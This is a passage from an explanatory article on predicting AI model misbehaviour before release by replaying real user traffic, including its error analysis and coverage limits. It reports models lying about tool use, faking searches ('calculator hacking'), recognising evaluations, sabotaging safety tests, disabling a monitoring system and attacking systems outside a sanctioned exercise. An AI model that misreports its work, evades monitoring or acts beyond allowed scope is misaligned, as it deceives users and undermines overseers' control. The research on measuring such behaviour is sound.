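| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
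| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest alternative to replaying traffic is to assume that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues scored both methods by how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The replay scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it did better). One behaviour, calculator hacking, accounts for almost nine-tenths of the deficit.

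They also split the behaviours by how much the rate changed. The replay's error was smaller than the error from assuming no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the other nine. This split is weak evidence of which method is better. The error from assuming no change is the size of the change, so the behaviours that changed most are the ones where that assumption did worst. A company also can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

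OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so a forecast of 10 might turn out to be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates stay the same as GPT-5.2's also gives a median error of about 1.5×. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. In their published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with observed rates is 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Much of the correlation therefore arises because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model.

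Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not significantly beat either alternative. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the new forecasts. The team later found an error in its Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it weakened the evidence that the replay predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. Because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat the corrected result as confirmation.

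### Why the calculator forecast failed

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had performed a search. The replay forecast that the rate would fall far below GPT-5.2's, to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Instead, the rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast like this can fail because people type different things to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This replay uses the same model and prompts as deployment, so a difference from the observed rate must come mainly from the simulated environment. Comparing it with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in prompts.

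The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that the replay ran on different software than real users get, and they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different pages from one week to the next.

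GPT-5.4 engaged in calculator hacking much less often in the replay than in real use, even though the sample included the kinds of prompts that lead to it. This is a failure of exchangeability rather than positivity. Sampling a million more conversations would have made the forecast more precise without correcting its error.

OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, which protects users' privacy but can also change the results. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, says this step may make the grader flag fabricated facts where there are none. It also warns of "significant biases" in some of the estimates.

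The mix of prompts matters less here, but it changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent traffic, although a longer period would capture more seasonal uses.

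### How easily models recognise tests

Exchangeability also fails if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests, depending on the group of tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

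A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated for alignment 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the replay. Nearly all of these mentions in the scheming tests came from one large set about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned being evaluated for alignment, even though the detector classified almost every conversation as a test.

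The figure may be lower for the replay than for real use because of a flaw in the replay. In an online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, one commenter suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without simulated tools.

A newer model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning did so 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so part of the gap may come from Astra's general tendency to mention tests. The replay rate was still well below the 41% to 51% that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in its own tests of Astra. Real conversations make a test harder to recognise, but the small gap for GPT-5.2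 may not hold for later models.

### Traffic that the main study excluded

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. From these, they excluded:

- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history;
- conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
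- use through the API, which lets other companies build products on the model;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- OpenAI employees' own conversations.

Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and others limit the study to one product. But all of them leave structural gaps, which a larger sample would not have filled.

The excluded uses could easily have different failure rates. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they don't want on record, such as self-harm or a crime. An attached contract gives the model more material to misreport than a short question does. Companies that use the API can write their own instructions and connect their own tools. The study doesn't measure whether any of these differences raises the failure rate.

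The observed rates for GPT-5.4 can't settle the question either, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the conversations they used to check the forecasts. Even if GPT-5.4 lied about tools in every API conversation, the forecast for that behaviour would look just as accurate.

Suppose the excluded traffic makes up 30% of all use. If a forecast of 12 failures per 100,000 is exactly right for the remaining 70%, those failures contribute 8.4 per 100,000 to the overall rate. Without an assumption about the excluded 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.4 to 30,008.4 per 100,000.

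The check also covered a short period, from seven to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. Some people may take longer than that to find new uses for a model, so a forecast that was accurate in March might not have been accurate in June.

### Coverage as a question of sample size

Williams and colleagues write that deployment simulation "largely decomposes coverage into a sample-size problem" and an auditing problem, meaning that a company needs to replay enough conversations and have a good enough method of finding misbehaviour in them. OpenAI adds that coverage therefore depends on computing power rather than on people's effort to write new tests.

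Replaying a large sample of conversations can cover rare contexts within the traffic that the company samples from. A random sample of 1,000 conversations can easily miss a context that makes up 0.1% of traffic, but a sample of 700,000 would contain about 700 conversations from it. None of the written test sets in the earlier audits covered rare contexts nearly as well.

Even when an audit includes the context in which a new misbehaviour occurs, the misbehaviour must appear often enough to be found. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000, for their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation allows for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, with at most a 5% chance that any of them appears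 fewer than ten times. It also assumes that the audit finds every misbehaviour that appears at least ten times.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. If its assumptions hold, any new kind was rarer than the threshold in the sampled traffic. The result is weaker evidence about individual contexts. If GPT-5.4 had a 1% chance of failing in some new way in each of the 700 conversations from that rare context, the sample would contain about seven such failures on average, with about an 83% chance of fewer than ten.

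A smaller replay before release would have a higher threshold. With 200,000 conversations, the same calculation gives 0.01%, or one reply in 10,000. OpenAI says its approach can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, but there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a replay of a million.

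The evidence that the audit can find new behaviours comes from one example. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that their automated audit would have found it in a replay run before that release. They call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

Replays also need a realistic environment, as the later forecast for GPT-5.4 shows. Suppose calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4. At the replayed rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain three or four cases, too few to count on finding it. At the real rate, there would have been about 70. If a replay suppresses a behaviour that is common in deployment, even a large sample combined with a perfect audit could miss it.

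None of these calculations applies to uses that don't exist yet. If the chatbot company had replayed a million old chats before launching its agent, a few might have contained requests such as "delete last year's invoices" from people who didn't know that the chatbot couldn't do it. With the new tools connected, those requests would test the agent a little. But most customers would have known not to ask, and the few who asked wouldn't have been halfway through a long file-editing task.

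Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their results aren't evidence that the method is robust to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning large changes in what a model can do. To help find rare failures, they propose sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for this with weights. But they note that this still wouldn't be enough if the old conversations don't bring out risks that come with new abilities.

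### Coding agents with simulated tools

In a separate study, Williams and colleagues extended the method to Codex, an agent that the main study excluded. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A single record can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

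The simulator had a record of the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the same as guessing.

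Simulated continuations can look real and still have the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. This agreement is most reassuring when the new model works like the old one. If the new model approaches a task very differently, the original record helps the simulator less, and the model's unusual choices may be the ones that matter most for safety.

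The study shows that replay can cover coding with tools, at least for one group of users. It used a subset of records that included the full state of the code, and all of them came from employees of an AI company. A customer who has never programmed may give vaguer instructions and be less likely to notice when the agent deletes something. OpenAI used a similar replay before releasing GPT-5.5 and described the results as mainly a signal about internal risk, because use outside the company differs.

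OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 internal tasks and gave the same warning. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The replay included only tasks with at least one tool call and a workspace that the researchers could reconstruct. The simulation was less realistic than in the first study, with the judge picking the simulated version 42.6% of the time. But both models faced the same simulator, so its flaws should affect the comparison between them less than each model's individual rate.

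Written tests can cover situations that employees' tasks rarely include. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges that seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rate in real use could be different. But a replay of ordinary coding work might never have tested for this behavior.

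### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The forecast rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which one would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

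These results are fairly good for conversations that were two to three years old. Participants had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to older models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. In a wider comparison that included two other OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check whether a failure rate is below a limit of one in 10,000.

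WildChat was much less reliable for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so it may have been averaged differently. A second measure, which allows for chance variation in rare events, also showed significantly larger errors for the six.

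Sheahan and Carroll suggest this is because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. If so, the experiment shows how a coverage gap affects a forecast. But they could check the forecast only against ChatGPT traffic, which contains much less agent work than Codex traffic, so the errors for coding agents could be even larger.

Another obstacle for outside researchers is that they usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but this difference could be due to chance.

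A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. If the second explanation is right, the agreement isn't evidence that WildChat covers the dangerous situations.
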